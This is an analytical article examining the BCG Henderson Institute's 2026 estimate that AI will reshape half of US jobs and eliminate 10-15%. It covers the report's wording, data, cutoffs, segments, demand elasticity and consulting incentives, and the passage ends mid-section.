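# BCG's 2026 estimate that AI will reshape half of US jobs

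## What the report says

On 3 April 2026 the BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), published an estimate of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect US employment. The institute estimates that AI will reshape 50% to 55% of US jobs (83 to 91 million) within two to three years, meaning that the jobs remain but the work in them changes. It estimates that AI could eliminate 10% to 15% of jobs (17 to 25 million) in about five years or later. These figures are based on BCG's count of roughly 165 million US jobs. The remaining third or so, including those of physicians and teachers, would see little change.

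Eight BCG employees wrote the report, led in the byline by Greg Emerson, who heads the technology and AI team at the BCG Institute. In *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026) argue that the amount of work AI can do does not alone determine how many people lose their jobs. Job losses also depend on whether AI does the work in place of a person or alongside one, and on whether customers buy much more of a product once AI has made it cheaper.

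### The terms

A task is a single activity, such as looking up a customer's account. A role, such as call centre representative, is a type of work that consists of many tasks. A job is one position within a role, so a bank with 400 call centre representatives has 400 jobs in that role. Emerson and colleagues assessed about 1,500 roles and converted the results into numbers of jobs.

Researchers call an occupation "exposed" to AI when AI could do or speed up a good part of its work. Readers often mistake exposure for job loss. According to Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin (2025), in *How many jobs will AI eliminate?*, exposure studies usually list the tasks that a technology can automate, find the occupations that contain those tasks, and add up all the jobs in occupations above some threshold. That total doesn't show whether employers would find the change worth paying for. Candelon and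 colleagues cite work by MIT economists who found that computer vision, which lets software interpret images, could automate at least one task in 36% of US private-sector jobs, but that automation made economic sense for only 8%. In *Workforce in motion*, from the rival consulting firm McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) also distinguish automation from "automation adoption", which they define as the deployment of the technology in real workflows.

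Substitution means that AI does the work in place of a person, while augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does the work, directs it or is responsible for it. Emerson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two roles in which companies already use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In a call centre, an agent can look up the account, explain the policy and go through the troubleshooting script on its own. People still handle exceptions and escalated calls, but the company needs fewer people. In software engineering, AI greatly speeds up routine work such as writing and testing code. But someone still has to design the system and weigh performance against cost, which Emerson and colleagues judge that AI could not take over in early 2026. The engineer and the AI therefore pass the work back and forth, and the company cannot simply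 automate one part of it.

François Candelon, who wrote the 2025 article with two colleagues, had run the BCG Henderson Institute, and his co-authors were BCG consultants with positions there. Their headline continued "Nobody really knows, and here's why". They listed several unknowns, including how fast and how deeply businesses would adopt AI, and how much more of a service people would buy if its price fell. For example, they asked how much more legal work clients would want if legal services became ten times cheaper. Without an answer, they thought the net effect on employment was nearly impossible to predict. Thirteen months later the institute published its own prediction, in which Emerson and colleagues try to estimate how demand would respond but leave the speed of adoption open.

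### The exact wording

The report begins with its larger figure and words it as a certainty, saying that AI "will" reshape 50% to 55% of US jobs within two to three years. It counts a job as reshaped if the job survives but AI "materially changes" the way people do it. This definition covers both marketers whose employers merge several specialisms into one broader role and lab technicians who use AI to flag odd test results but whose work otherwise stays the same. The report gives no test that an outsider could apply in a workplace to decide whether a job has changed "materially".

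BCG is less definite about the smaller figure, in both wording and timing. It says 10% to 15% of US jobs "could be eliminated" five years from now "or perhaps further in the future".

Both claims are worded differently in the notes on method, a few pages later. There, 50% to 55% of jobs "could be" reshaped, and 10% to 15% are vulnerable "over the next four to five years". This wording is softer about reshaping and firmer about losses than the opening. Counting from April 2026, the reshaping would happen by 2028 or 2029 in both versions. The losses would happen by 2030 or 2031 according to the notes, and in 2031 or at an unspecified later date according to the opening.

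### What the estimate leaves out

Emerson and colleagues write that their analysis "is not intended to be an unemployment forecast", and they add in the notes on method that it does not forecast "near-term layoffs". The model leaves out inflation, interest rates, trade policy, recessions and geopolitics, all of which affect employment. It also does not estimate how many jobs AI will create, though they expect an "unspecified but meaningful" number. The 10% to 15% is therefore a gross loss. People whose jobs disappear may find others, and total employment could rise over the same years even if the estimate is correct.

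The estimate covers only large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and self-driving vehicles. BCG left out all other robotics on the grounds that few industries use it at scale and that this will not change soon enough to matter. It also assumed that AI gets no better than the best models of early 2026. This assumption seems the most fragile, since the figures reach to 2031 or beyond. BCG concedes that if AI could consistently do open-ended work requiring judgment, on its own and at a human level, many roles would move from augmentation to substitution and the framework would need revisiting. The two figures are probably best read as estimates of what the AI of early 2026 would do to US jobs once companies had had some years to install it.

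BCG says its model cannot solve for the speed of adoption, and no step in the published method produces a date. BCG does give reasons for expecting reshaping to come before elimination. To remove people from a process, a company has to redesign it, write down knowledge that employees carry in their heads, and find integration specialists, who are scarce. If people stay in the process, they can deal with whatever the AI gets wrong. Even in contact centres, where the tools are among the most mature, BCG finds that AI has reached only a limited part of the industry. Emerson made the same point to The New York Times, in a remark reproduced in BCG's *The Impact of AI on Jobs*: full replacement is "much, much slower because the implementation is harder". These reasons support the order of events, but the specific numbers of years rest on the consultants' experience with clients, which readers cannot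 check.

### How the wording changed in retelling

The report says the job losses could come in five years or later. Within a week, BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, had left out the possibility of a later date, writing "In five years, 10% to 15% could be eliminated" in *AI and the Changing Face of Work* (2026), his 8 April brief to clients and subscribers. CBS News' *AI will affect more than half of all U.S. jobs, analysis finds* places the losses "over the next five years" and says BCG examined 1,500 jobs, although the report refers to 1,500 roles. FOX 29's *AI expected to reshape most jobs, not replace them* repeats the CBS time frame and calls the analysis, which covers only the United States, a "global report". It does tell readers that the projections do not account for all economic factors or for future developments in AI. By 1 May, the time frame had become "within five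 years" in Moho Amer's *AI Set to Reshape Up to 55% of Jobs in the US* (2026).

Journalists are not entirely to blame for this. "Over the next five years" is close to the wording in the notes on method, and a reporter who took the time frame from there did nothing wrong.

McIntyre (2026) makes a more serious error in *AI Could Destroy 25 Million US Jobs*, published on 20 April by the financial site 24/7 Wall St. The headline uses the top of BCG's range, and the article adds BCG's figure to a current unemployment rate of 5% and draws comparisons with the Great Depression. BCG's report rules out this calculation, which assumes that everyone whose job disappears stays out of work permanently and that nobody creates a new job in the meantime.

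BCG has read too much into the estimate in the other direction. According to the summary of its June podcast, *Why Doomsayers Are Wrong About AI Job Loss* (2026), Emerson argues that fears of mass unemployment are overblown and that AI will reshape "three to four times more jobs than it replaces". The ratio is reasonable, since the two ranges allow anything from about 3.3 to 5.5. But the analysis does not forecast unemployment, so it cannot show that unemployment will soar or that it will stay low, and Emerson needs other evidence to dismiss those fears.

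These differences affect how the forecast should be judged. Suppose that by April 2031 AI has eliminated 4% of the jobs that existed in 2026. The estimate was far too high if the deadline was "within five years", but it is not yet due if the deadline was "or perhaps further in the future", and it never has to come due because BCG names no final date. The word "could" makes the estimate even harder to test, because BCG attaches no probability to the outcome. The fairest deadline is probably the four to five years given in the notes on method, where BCG explains how it arrived at the number. On that reading the estimate comes due between April 2030 and April 2031. The test should also count the positions that employers have removed because of AI, since the unemployment rate would not show whether the estimate was right.

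### The advice, and who sells it

Emerson and colleagues address the report to chief executives and end it with advice. They recommend planning the workforce as part of competitive strategy instead of letting staffing follow from automation. They want companies to use AI to redesign work, not only to cut costs, and to adopt new measures of success, such as revenue per employee, because the gains from redesign are harder to see than a smaller payroll. They also recommend retraining employees continually and opening routes into other positions. They advise care in what companies tell staff, since other employees may resist the technology if a company starts with its most replaceable roles. They warn that companies that cut more people than AI can replace will lose productivity, knowledge and their best employees, and that companies that change too little will fall behind competitors. Matthew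 Kropp, the second-named author, told CBS News that many employers were reacting with a "knee-jerk" round of layoffs, which he called "indiscriminate" and harmful to the companies themselves.

BCG makes money from much of what the report describes. Schweizer described the firm's work to The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 in nearly the same words as the report, saying "We help them redesign workflows and upskill their organization." He said companies had a near "infinite need" for help with AI. In about three quarters of BCG's largest AI projects, the fee now depends on results such as lower costs or higher revenue growth. In its annual results of 23 April, BCG (2026) put AI and technology services at over 40% of its $14.4 billion revenue for 2025. Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026) puts AI services alone at 25%, which would be about $3.6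 billion. In BCG's press release, 25% is the yearly growth of AI services rather than their share of revenue, though the two figures may both be right. Less than six weeks before the report came out, BCG (2026) expanded a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to sell companies AI strategy and the redesign of their operations. In November 2026 BCG announced a similar collaboration with Microsoft Frontier Company, in which both sides are investing.

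As a consulting firm, BCG benefits from a forecast in which most jobs survive but more than half of them need redesign and retraining, starting now. Clients would have less to buy if BCG had found that AI would change little, and retraining would look pointless if it had found that AI would simply replace people. This doesn't make the estimate wrong. BCG sees inside many companies as they install AI, and its consultants may well know things about the pace of change that academic researchers don't. But its commercial interest is a reason to examine the method closely, especially where BCG had to use its own judgment: which tasks it counted as automatable, where it set the cutoffs between groups of roles, and how it decided whether AI would replace or assist the people in a given role.

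## How BCG's model sorts jobs

BCG first estimates the share of each role's working time spent on tasks that current AI could do, which it calls automation potential. It then tests every role for substitution and demand, except those with a low share. BCG uses the results to sort all the roles into six segments, and both headline figures come from the sizes of those segments.

### The data

BCG took its list of roles and its headcounts from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles workforce statistics from LinkedIn profiles and other public career data. According to Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, the company starts with tens of millions of job titles, compares the activities people describe under each one, and merges similar titles into increasingly broad roles. BCG used the version with about 1,500 roles.

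Online profiles are a lopsided sample of the workforce. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) puts the company's coverage at about 65% of US workers, with white-collar employees, large firms and cities overrepresented. Revelio corrects for this with weights based on official occupation counts. If only a quarter of Vermont's nurses have a profile, for example, each nurse that Revelio finds counts as four. The weights correct the totals for whole occupations, but they help less with finer roles inside an occupation, where the split still depends largely on who keeps a profile. Revelio's customer guide, *Datasets*, recommends using no more than 150 roles for headcounts, but BCG used 1,500. Random errors in small roles mostly cancel out when BCG adds the roles up, so this is a bigger problem for statements about a particular role than for national totals.

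The 165 million jobs come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives 164.5 million people in work in the January household survey and about 158.6 million payroll jobs in the survey of employers. BCG evidently used the household figure, which includes farm workers and many self-employed people. It therefore counts employed people rather than jobs, so someone with two jobs counts once. The two figures differ by about 4%, which hardly affects the percentages.

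BCG took the tasks within each role from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists about 18,800 tasks for roughly 1,000 occupations. BCG doesn't explain how it matched 1,500 roles to this smaller number of occupations. For its own statistics, Revelio assigns each position to the O\*NET occupation with the most similar description, but publishes figures only for broad groups because the detailed matches contain errors. If BCG used the same matches, some of its roles share the same task list.

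### Which tasks count as automatable

BCG counts a task as automatable if it meets five criteria:

1. The task does not need a significant human physical presence or much work by hand.
2. It does not call for substantial emotional intelligence, negotiation or complex judgment about people.
3. It has enough structure that nobody has to deal with excessive ambiguity or reason in an open-ended way.
4. An AI agent could observe or obtain the information it needs.
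5. Rules, precedents or established procedures determine the outcome.

Looking up a bank balance meets all five criteria, but calming a customer whose savings have vanished doesn't meet the second, even if AI could handle the paperwork well afterwards.

This test is strict as worded, and some of BCG's results are hard to reconcile with it. BCG places academic researchers and content marketers above its 40% cutoff. Read literally, the criteria would mean that both groups spend at least 40% of their time on tasks where rules or established procedures determine the outcome. Whoever scored these tasks probably interpreted the criteria more loosely than BCG worded them, which is easy to do because the criteria depend so much on words like "substantial" and "excessive".

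Emerson and colleagues mention only "a structured rubric" and don't disclose who or what did the scoring. Applying five criteria to 18,800 tasks takes about 94,000 judgments, so a language model seems more likely than a team of consultants. BCG also doesn't report checking whether two scorers would agree, or whether people in the roles would find the scores accurate. Such details affect the result. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that choices within a scoring method change which workers count as exposed.

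BCG then adds up the share of working time spent on automatable tasks. Time is a better weight than a count of tasks, since a role may include a dozen small clerical duties that together take an hour a week. But O\*NET doesn't record hours; its *Task Ratings* file contains ratings of how important, relevant and frequent each task is. BCG must have estimated the hours some other way, and it doesn't say how.

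Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, show how much can depend on that estimate. For every pair of tasks in an occupation, they asked a language model which takes longer each time a worker does it. They then calculated durations that fitted the ranking, the O\*NET frequencies and a seven-hour day, dropping parts of the ranking where no solution existed. They used these durations to weight a widely used measure of exposure by time. For massage therapists, the exposed share fell from 44% of tasks to 16% of working time, because treatment plans and records take up little of the day. For actuaries, it rose from 37% to 89%. With a cutoff at 40%, massage therapists would drop below it and actuaries would rise above it. Exposure is a looser test than BCG's five criteria, so these figures can't correct BCG's, but they suggest how much the time estimate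 alone can change a role's result.

The new weights also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Customer service representatives, the nearest official occupation to BCG's call centre representatives, dropped off the list. Quick transactions, such as updating a record, make up a larger share of their tasks than of their working time. The occupation may still be well above BCG's cutoff. Its time estimates are also the least certain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had workers in five occupations rank their own tasks by length, and the rankings matched the estimates least well among the 11 customer service representatives.

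### The cutoffs at 40% and 25%

BCG excludes roles with an automation potential below 40% from its main analysis because it thinks companies are less likely to prioritize them in the next four to five years. It expects AI to become part of daily work in roles between 25% and 40%, and little to change in roles below 25%. Roles above 40% account for 43% of US jobs, and BCG applies its tests of substitution and demand only to these roles.

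BCG gives two reasons for choosing 40%. It is the average automation potential of all US occupations, and it is the point after which redesigning a role "becomes a stronger business case". It would be a coincidence if the average and that point were both 40%.

Because the cutoff is an average, it is a relative standard. Suppose a new generation of models raises the automation potential of every role by ten percentage points, which lifts the average to 50%. If the cutoff rises too, the same roles qualify as before, although AI can now do much more of the country's work. If the cutoff stays at 40%, every role that used to score between 30% and 40% also qualifies. BCG doesn't say which it would do, and the two choices would produce quite different forecasts.

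The business case also depends on wages, the price of the software and how many people do the same work, as well as the share of hours. A bank might gain more by automating 30% of a role with 5,000 employees than 60% of a role with 12. BCG shows no data on the share at which redesign becomes profitable, and it offers even less support for the 25% threshold. Yet its model can place a role at 41% among those that lose jobs but not one at 39%, however routine the work or fixed the demand.

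### Whether AI replaces people or helps them

For the roles above 40%, BCG judges whether AI would substitute for people or augment them. It scores each role on two dimensions. The first, human interaction and judgment, is how much good work depends on trust, persuasion and reading other people's emotions. The second, process structure and repeatability, is how much the work follows fixed steps rather than involving open-ended problems with frequent exceptions. Low scores point to substitution and high scores to augmentation.

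Much of this repeats BCG's criteria for tasks, including the phrase "emotional intelligence, negotiation, or complex interpersonal judgment." So the same opinion about a role counts twice, first in estimating how much of the role AI could do and again in deciding whether AI would replace the people in it. A scorer who underrates how much a role depends on these skills is more likely both to put it over the 40% line and to class it as substitution.

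BCG publishes no scores and no rule for combining them, and many roles would score low on one dimension and high on the other. Someone else could therefore apply the same test to a job and reach the opposite answer. For example, BCG's description of high-scoring roles includes persuasion, which is central to selling insurance. But BCG classes insurance sales agents as open to substitution, on the grounds that AI can find promising customers, produce quotes and compare policies.

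In its best-known example, BCG treats call centres and software engineering differently because a company can separate the automatable tasks from the rest in one but not in the other. That is a good argument, but neither dimension of BCG's test measures separability directly. A role could be half rigid procedure and half delicate judgment, and what happens to it would depend on whether one person has to do both.

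### Whether customers would buy more

Finally, BCG asks whether customers would buy much more of the output if it were cheaper, which it calls demand expandability. It again considers two factors.

Demand headroom is BCG's term for how much more output customers would buy if AI made it cheaper or quicker to produce. BCG measures it partly by price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. It estimates this for each industry by comparing past changes in prices and output, after adjusting for overall economic growth. It also looks at job openings, adjusted for normal staff turnover, and takes an unusually high rate of openings year after year as a sign that an industry's employers can't meet existing demand.

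Structural scalability depends on whether the industry could supply the extra output and whether it would need more people to do so. Expensive equipment, long lead times, licences and years of training all make a role less scalable.

Emerson and colleagues connect this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. The classic example is coal in the 1860s. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox applies to labour when demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to price and technology can't easily replace the workers. Under those conditions, making tasks cheaper expands the occupation. BCG tests for roughly the same two conditions, and only one of its six segments meets both.

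### The six segments

The segments cover all US jobs. Emerson and colleagues give these shares and examples:

| Segment | Automation potential | Effect of AI | Demand | Share of jobs | BCG's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Above 40% | Augments | Expandable | 5% | Software engineers, many lawyers |
| Rebalanced | Above 40% | Augments | Bounded | 14% | Content marketers, academic researchers |
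| Divergent | Above 40% | Substitutes | Expandable | 12% | Insurance sales agents, IT support technicians |
| Substituted | Above 40% | Substitutes | Bounded | 12% | Call centre representatives, certain financial analysts |
| Enabled | 25% to 40% | Not tested | Not tested | 23% | Clinical assistants, lab technicians |
| Limited-exposure | Below 25% | Not tested | Not tested | 34% | Physicians, teachers |

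BCG expects employment in amplified roles to hold or grow, and wages may rise as companies compete for skilled people. In rebalanced roles, headcount may stay steady while the work gets harder.

In divergent roles, AI affects junior and senior workers differently. In IT support, AI takes over the simple tickets that juniors used to handle, while growing and more complex systems keep senior technicians busy. Insurers could reach small businesses that now have too little cover, so experienced agents would have more complex policies to sell even as routine positions disappear. BCG points out that this creates a problem, because the senior people in these roles mostly learned their judgment in the junior positions that AI would remove.

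BCG expects net job losses in substituted roles and downward pressure on the pay of those who remain. Financial analysts fall into this group when reporting cycles and internal decisions fix how much analysis a company wants. Enabled roles keep their structure, though a clinical assistant, for example, may use AI to take notes during a patient's visit. BCG expects AI to help only with isolated tasks in limited-exposure roles.

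Lawyers are a strange fit for the amplified segment. BCG argues that cheaper legal work would bring in clients for compliance, regulatory review and contracts, which seems plausible. But lawyers need a degree, a licence and years of training, which BCG lists as barriers that limit scalability. The published method doesn't show whether BCG let strong demand outweigh weak scalability or judged lawyers as a special case.

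### Software engineers and call centre representatives

BCG separates these two occupations based on demand as much as on what AI can do. Companies want much more software than they can afford, so BCG expects them to order more as engineers become more productive. As evidence, it cites the growth in engineering headcount since ChatGPT came out in 2022. That growth is consistent with the argument, but it doesn't show how many engineers companies would have hired without AI.

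The number of calls to a call centre depends largely on how many customers there are and how often they need help. In his April brief for BCG, Schweizer adds that people are unlikely to call much more often just because the wait is shorter. Calls might still rise, because many companies make support slow or hard to find to limit what it costs them, and they might offer more of it if it were nearly free. But AI would answer most of the extra calls, so only the complicated ones would create more work for representatives. BCG accepts that some representatives could move into work such as building relationships with customers, but it still expects the role as a whole to shrink.

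BCG says demand for software can expand "without question", but calls it "an open question" whether newer models will master system design, security checks and the integration of complex systems. If they do, engineers would move from the amplified category to the divergent one, and BCG would expect a smaller group of senior engineers to produce far more software. Whether BCG counts this large, well-paid occupation as safe or as partly at risk therefore depends on one judgment about AI's abilities in early 2026.

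### An invented role

A warranty coordinator at an appliance maker who works 40 hours a week can illustrate how the model sorts jobs. The role and the figures are invented.

| Task | Hours a week | Automatable? |
|---|---|---|
| Check claims against the warranty terms | 12 | Yes |
| Write standard replies to customers | 8 | Yes |
| Update records and compile reports | 6 | Yes |
| Negotiate with customers after a refusal | 6 | No: negotiation |
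| Inspect returned parts | 5 | No: work by hand |
| Decide cases that no rule covers | 3 | No: open-ended |

The automatable tasks take 26 of the 40 hours, so the automation potential is 65%. A simple count of tasks would give three out of six, or 50%. Both figures are far above the cutoff, so BCG would go on to its other tests. Most of the work is routine and follows written terms, so suppose BCG scores the role low on both dimensions and expects substitution.

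The model then uses demand to assign the job to a segment. At the appliance maker, the number of claims depends on how many machines break, which doesn't rise when claims become cheaper to process. Demand is therefore bounded, so the role falls in the substituted segment.

Suppose instead that the coordinator works for a firm that sells claims handling to small repair shops, most of which can't afford it at today's price. If AI cuts the price, many of them sign up. The coordinator's tasks, hours and 65% automation potential are the same as before, but the role is now divergent. If BCG had given more weight to the negotiations and the unusual cases, and so expected AI to augment the coordinator, it would have classed the role as rebalanced at the appliance maker and amplified at the claims firm.

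A job's category also depends on how many hours each task takes. If checking claims took one hour a week instead of 12, and the other 11 went to negotiation, the tasks would be the same but only 15 of the 40 hours (37.5%) would be automatable. The role would then be classed as enabled, and BCG would not assess substitution or demand.

### When cheaper output saves jobs

BCG gives no formula for how strongly demand would have to respond to keep AI from reducing employment. The following derivation is an illustration and not part of BCG's model.

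Let *a* be the share of labour that AI removes from each unit of output, and *s* labour's original share of the unit's cost. Assume that AI costs nothing and companies pass all their savings on to customers. If a unit used to cost 1, labour accounted for *s* and everything else for 1 − *s*. Labour now costs *s*(1 − *a*), so the unit costs 1 − *sa*, and the price falls in the same proportion.

With a price elasticity of demand *ε*, assumed constant, customers buy (1 − *sa*)^(−*ε*) times as much as before. Each unit needs 1 − *a* times as much labour. Multiplying the two gives the change in employment:

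(1 − *a*)(1 − *sa*)^(−*ε*)

Jobs hold when this equals 1, which happens at *ε* = ln(1 − *a*) / ln(1 − *sa*).

If labour makes up 60% of an industry's costs and AI removes 40% of the labour per unit, the price falls by 24%. If customers buy no more than before, employment falls by 40%. At a price elasticity of demand of 1, they buy about 32% more, and employment still falls by 21%. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.86 and grows above that.

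The assumptions that AI is free and that customers get all the savings both favour jobs. Changing one thing at a time gives the following:

| Case | Fall in price | Elasticity at which jobs hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI removes 40% of labour; labour is 60% of cost | 24% | 1.86 |
| AI removes 65% of labour | 39% | 2.12 |
| AI costs a quarter of the wages it saves | 18% | 2.57 |
| Companies keep half the savings | 12% | 4.0 |
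| Labour is only 30% of cost | 12% | 4.0 |

An elasticity above 1 is enough to save jobs only if labour is the entire cost. This is a problem for BCG's label "expandable", because BCG treats an industry as more elastic when its output is "especially responsive" to price but sets no minimum elasticity. An industry with an elasticity of 1.3 could be among the most responsive in the country and still lose jobs.

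*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a much more detailed simulation of a labour market where AI workers compete with people for positions and firms take time to fill them. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 it rises by 0.7 points, and at 8 the change is indistinguishable from zero. AI does about a third of the work in every case, but when demand is elastic, firms grow enough to keep their human workers as well. In the low-elasticity case, most of the lost employment comes from reduced hiring and the rest from dismissals.

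The derivation also raises a doubt about BCG's forecast that headcount will stay steady in the rebalanced roles, which make up 14% of jobs. The formula gives the same result whether AI replaces people or helps them. If an AI assistant lets a marketer produce the same campaign in 40% less time and clients don't order more campaigns than before, the employer needs 40% fewer hours of marketing.

BCG would probably reply that marketers use the free time to make more content and target it better, as in its own example. Demand for content then isn't really bounded, but the marketing budget is fixed. A fixed budget means an elasticity of exactly 1, since clients spend the same amount and get more for it. The number of jobs then stays the same if wages are the only cost. If labour is 60% of the cost, the earlier example gives a 21% job loss. So BCG may be about right for roles where nearly all the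 money goes on people, and too optimistic for the others.

### How well BCG can measure demand

The elasticity is hard to estimate, and BCG's method has a well-known flaw. When a price falls because production became cheaper, the increase in sales can be used to measure how customers respond to price. But a price can also rise because customers want more of the product, and then price and output go up together. Industry records contain both kinds of change. Economists usually separate them by looking for an event that affected only the cost of production, such as a crop failure, but BCG describes no such step. Its adjustment for growth in the whole economy removes general booms and slumps, but not changes in demand for one industry's products.

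A simple comparison of output with price can greatly understate the elasticity of demand. Suppose the true elasticity is 2 and producers supply 1% more when the price rises by 1%. If independent shifts in demand and supply have equal variance, the comparison gives an elasticity of 0.5. If the demand shifts have twice the variance of the supply shifts, it gives zero. The industry would then appear to have bounded demand, even though cheaper output would create jobs there, as in the earlier example. Because the method tends to understate elasticity, it would lead BCG to put too many roles in the rebalanced and substituted segments.

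BCG's measure of output adds to the problem. It uses US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) figures for value added, which is an industry's output minus the goods and services it buys from others, both adjusted for prices. But customers pay for the whole product. If a printer's own work makes up half the price of a book, a 10% cut in the price of that work lowers the book's price by only 5%. An elasticity of 2 for books then looks like an elasticity of 1 for printing.

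Most price changes in such records are also small, while AI might cut some prices by a quarter or more. Customers may respond quite differently to a cut that large. How customers respond when legal fees fall by a few per cent is a poor guide to what would happen if legal services became ten times cheaper, the case that Candelon and his colleagues asked about in 2025.

BCG sorts individual roles, but the job openings survey it used "does not collect information by occupation", according to BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*. The survey's figures are for broad industries such as finance and insurance. Unless BCG had occupation data from another source, it started with the same signal of unmet demand for a call centre representative and an actuary at the same insurer. BCG doesn't explain how it told them apart. Its reasons for the two main examples are general observations about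 software backlogs and call volumes, not the industry figures, so it may have relied heavily on judgment for other roles too.

Applying an industry's elasticity to a single role has another problem. Suppose call centre representatives account for 2% of a bank's costs and AI removes 40% of their labour. The bank's total costs would fall by 0.8%, and demand for banking would need an elasticity of about 64, which no bank has, for the resulting growth in business to save the representatives' jobs. But AI would probably make other work at the bank cheaper too. If it cut the bank's total costs by 24%, the required elasticity would drop back to 1.86, because the representatives would benefit from savings in other departments. How a role should be sorted therefore depends on what AI does to all the roles around it, but BCG sorts each role separately.

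## How the two headline figures are calculated

BCG describes how it turned its six segments into the two headline figures. It doesn't publish the automation potential of any role, so nobody outside the firm can repeat the calculation exactly. The published segment sizes allow a close reconstruction, but its averages are guesses that fit BCG's results.

### The share that could be eliminated

Only two segments contribute to the 10% to 15% figure. In substituted roles, AI replaces people and demand would not grow much, so Emerson and colleagues multiply the number of jobs by the role's automation potential. In divergent roles, AI also replaces people but demand can grow, so they multiply again by a "demand-expansion adjustment" of 0.5 to 1. A role with 100,000 jobs and an automation potential of 60% has 60,000 vulnerable jobs if substituted, and between 30,000 and 60,000 if divergent.

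Each of these segments contains 12% of US jobs. Let *a* be the average automation potential, assumed equal in both, and *k* the average demand adjustment. The vulnerable share of all US jobs, in per cent, is then

*L* = 12*a* + 12*ak*

With *a* at 0.6, *L* runs from 10.8% (*k* = 0.5) to 14.4% (*k* = 1), which matches BCG's range of 10% to 15% if BCG rounded to the nearest five percentage points. *L* stays within that range at every permitted *k* for any *a* between about 0.56 and 0.63.

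BCG's overall average of 40% provides a rough check on the guess of 0.6. If every job has equal weight in that average, and limited-exposure roles average 20% and enabled roles 32.5%, the roles above the cutoff must average about 60%. If limited-exposure roles average only 12.5%, that figure rises to 66%. So 0.6 is plausible, though the check covers all four segments above the cutoff, not just the two that lose jobs.

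The source of the 10% to 15% range is less clear. Varying *k* alone makes the top of the range a third higher than the bottom, but 15% is 50% higher than 10%. If BCG gave every divergent role its own adjustment, adding up the roles would produce one number, not a range. BCG may have varied the automation potential too. With *k* fixed at 0.75, for example, values of *a* from 0.48 to 0.71 produce 10% to 15%. Readers therefore can't tell whether the range reflects uncertainty about customers, uncertainty about AI, or rounding.

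### The share that AI reshapes

BCG counts as reshaped all the amplified, rebalanced and enabled jobs, plus whatever remains of the substituted and divergent jobs after the losses. In per cent of US jobs:

*R* = 5 + 14 + 23 + (24 − *L*) = 66 − *L*

If *L* is between 10% and 15%, *R* is between 51% and 56%. BCG's published range of 50% to 55% matches this, allowing for rounding in the segment sizes.

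BCG counts a job as "reshaped" if it is in a role above the 25% cutoff and AI doesn't eliminate it. The two headline figures therefore always add up to about 66%, the share of jobs in roles above the cutoff, and a higher estimate of losses lowers the estimate of reshaping. BCG didn't separately measure how much the work in the reshaped jobs would change.

This also means BCG's title, *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, was bound to be true once BCG had sorted the roles, whatever scores it gave the substituted and divergent ones. If AI could do all the work in those roles and demand didn't respond, AI would eliminate 24% of US jobs, and the formula would still count 42% as reshaped.

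In 2025, Candelon and colleagues criticised job-loss forecasts for adding up all the jobs in occupations above some threshold of automatability. BCG's 66% is the same kind of total. BCG improves on the older method by using tests of substitution and demand to divide the total between reshaped and eliminated jobs, but these tests don't affect the size of the total, which depends on the 25% cutoff.

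In its June podcast, BCG gave a ratio of three to four reshaped jobs for each one replaced. Since the shares of jobs reshaped and replaced add up to 66%, that ratio implies losses of between about 13% and 16.5%. At BCG's low estimate of 10% of jobs lost, the ratio would be 5.6 to one. The podcast's reassuring ratio therefore implies losses in the upper part of BCG's range or above it.

The enabled segment, which has 23% of US jobs, makes up more than two fifths of the reshaped total. Without it, the reshaped share falls to between 28% and 33%. One reason to leave it out is that Emerson and colleagues say AI will change how people in enabled roles perform tasks without "fundamentally altering how work is structured". Yet they introduce the 50% to 55% figure by saying that many employees will face "radically new expectations for how they work and what they produce". That hardly describes lab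 technicians, though it may describe marketers who take on several specialisms.

Kropp told CBS News that what people do in reshaped jobs "will be different". A lab technician's work would be different in that sense, so BCG can defend the larger number as a count of jobs that AI noticeably affects. A figure closer to 30% is a better estimate of how many jobs will require a new job description.

### How much the cutoffs matter

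BCG doesn't publish how many jobs lie just above or below each cutoff, so the table gives rough estimates. It starts from *a* = 0.6 and changes one input at a time. The estimates assume that jobs are spread evenly within the limited-exposure and enabled segments, and evenly between 40% and 80% in the substituted and divergent segments. They also assume that roles newly above the 40% cutoff divide among the segments in the same proportions as the roles already above it.

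| Case | Vulnerable | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|
| BCG's cutoffs | 11–14% | 52–55% |
| Upper cutoff at 35% instead of 40% | 12–16% | 50–54% |
| Upper cutoff at 45% | 10–13% | 53–56% |
| Lower cutoff at 20% instead of 25% | 11–14% | 58–62% |
| Lower cutoff at 30% | 11–14% | 44–48% |
| Rebalanced roles lose jobs as substituted ones do | 19–23% | 43–47% |

Moving the 40% cutoff by five points changes the vulnerable share by only one or two points, because the roles near the cutoff have the lowest automation potential of the roles that lose jobs.

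The reshaped share is much more sensitive to the 25% cutoff. Moving the cutoff five percentage points either way changes the share by seven or eight points, more than the width of BCG's published range, so the claim that AI will reshape "more than half" of US jobs depends on where the cutoff is set.

Job losses change most in the last row, which drops BCG's doubtful assumption that headcount in rebalanced roles will hold steady. If these roles also had an average automation potential of 60% and lost jobs at the same rate as substituted roles, BCG's job-loss estimate would rise by 8.4 percentage points, or nearly 14 million jobs. That is an extreme case, but even a quarter of that increase would add about two points.

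### Compared with ordinary layoffs

BCG's notes on method give a period of four to five years. Over that period, the 16.5 to 25 million vulnerable jobs average between 3.3 million a year (the low figure over five years) and 6.2 million a year (the high figure over four).

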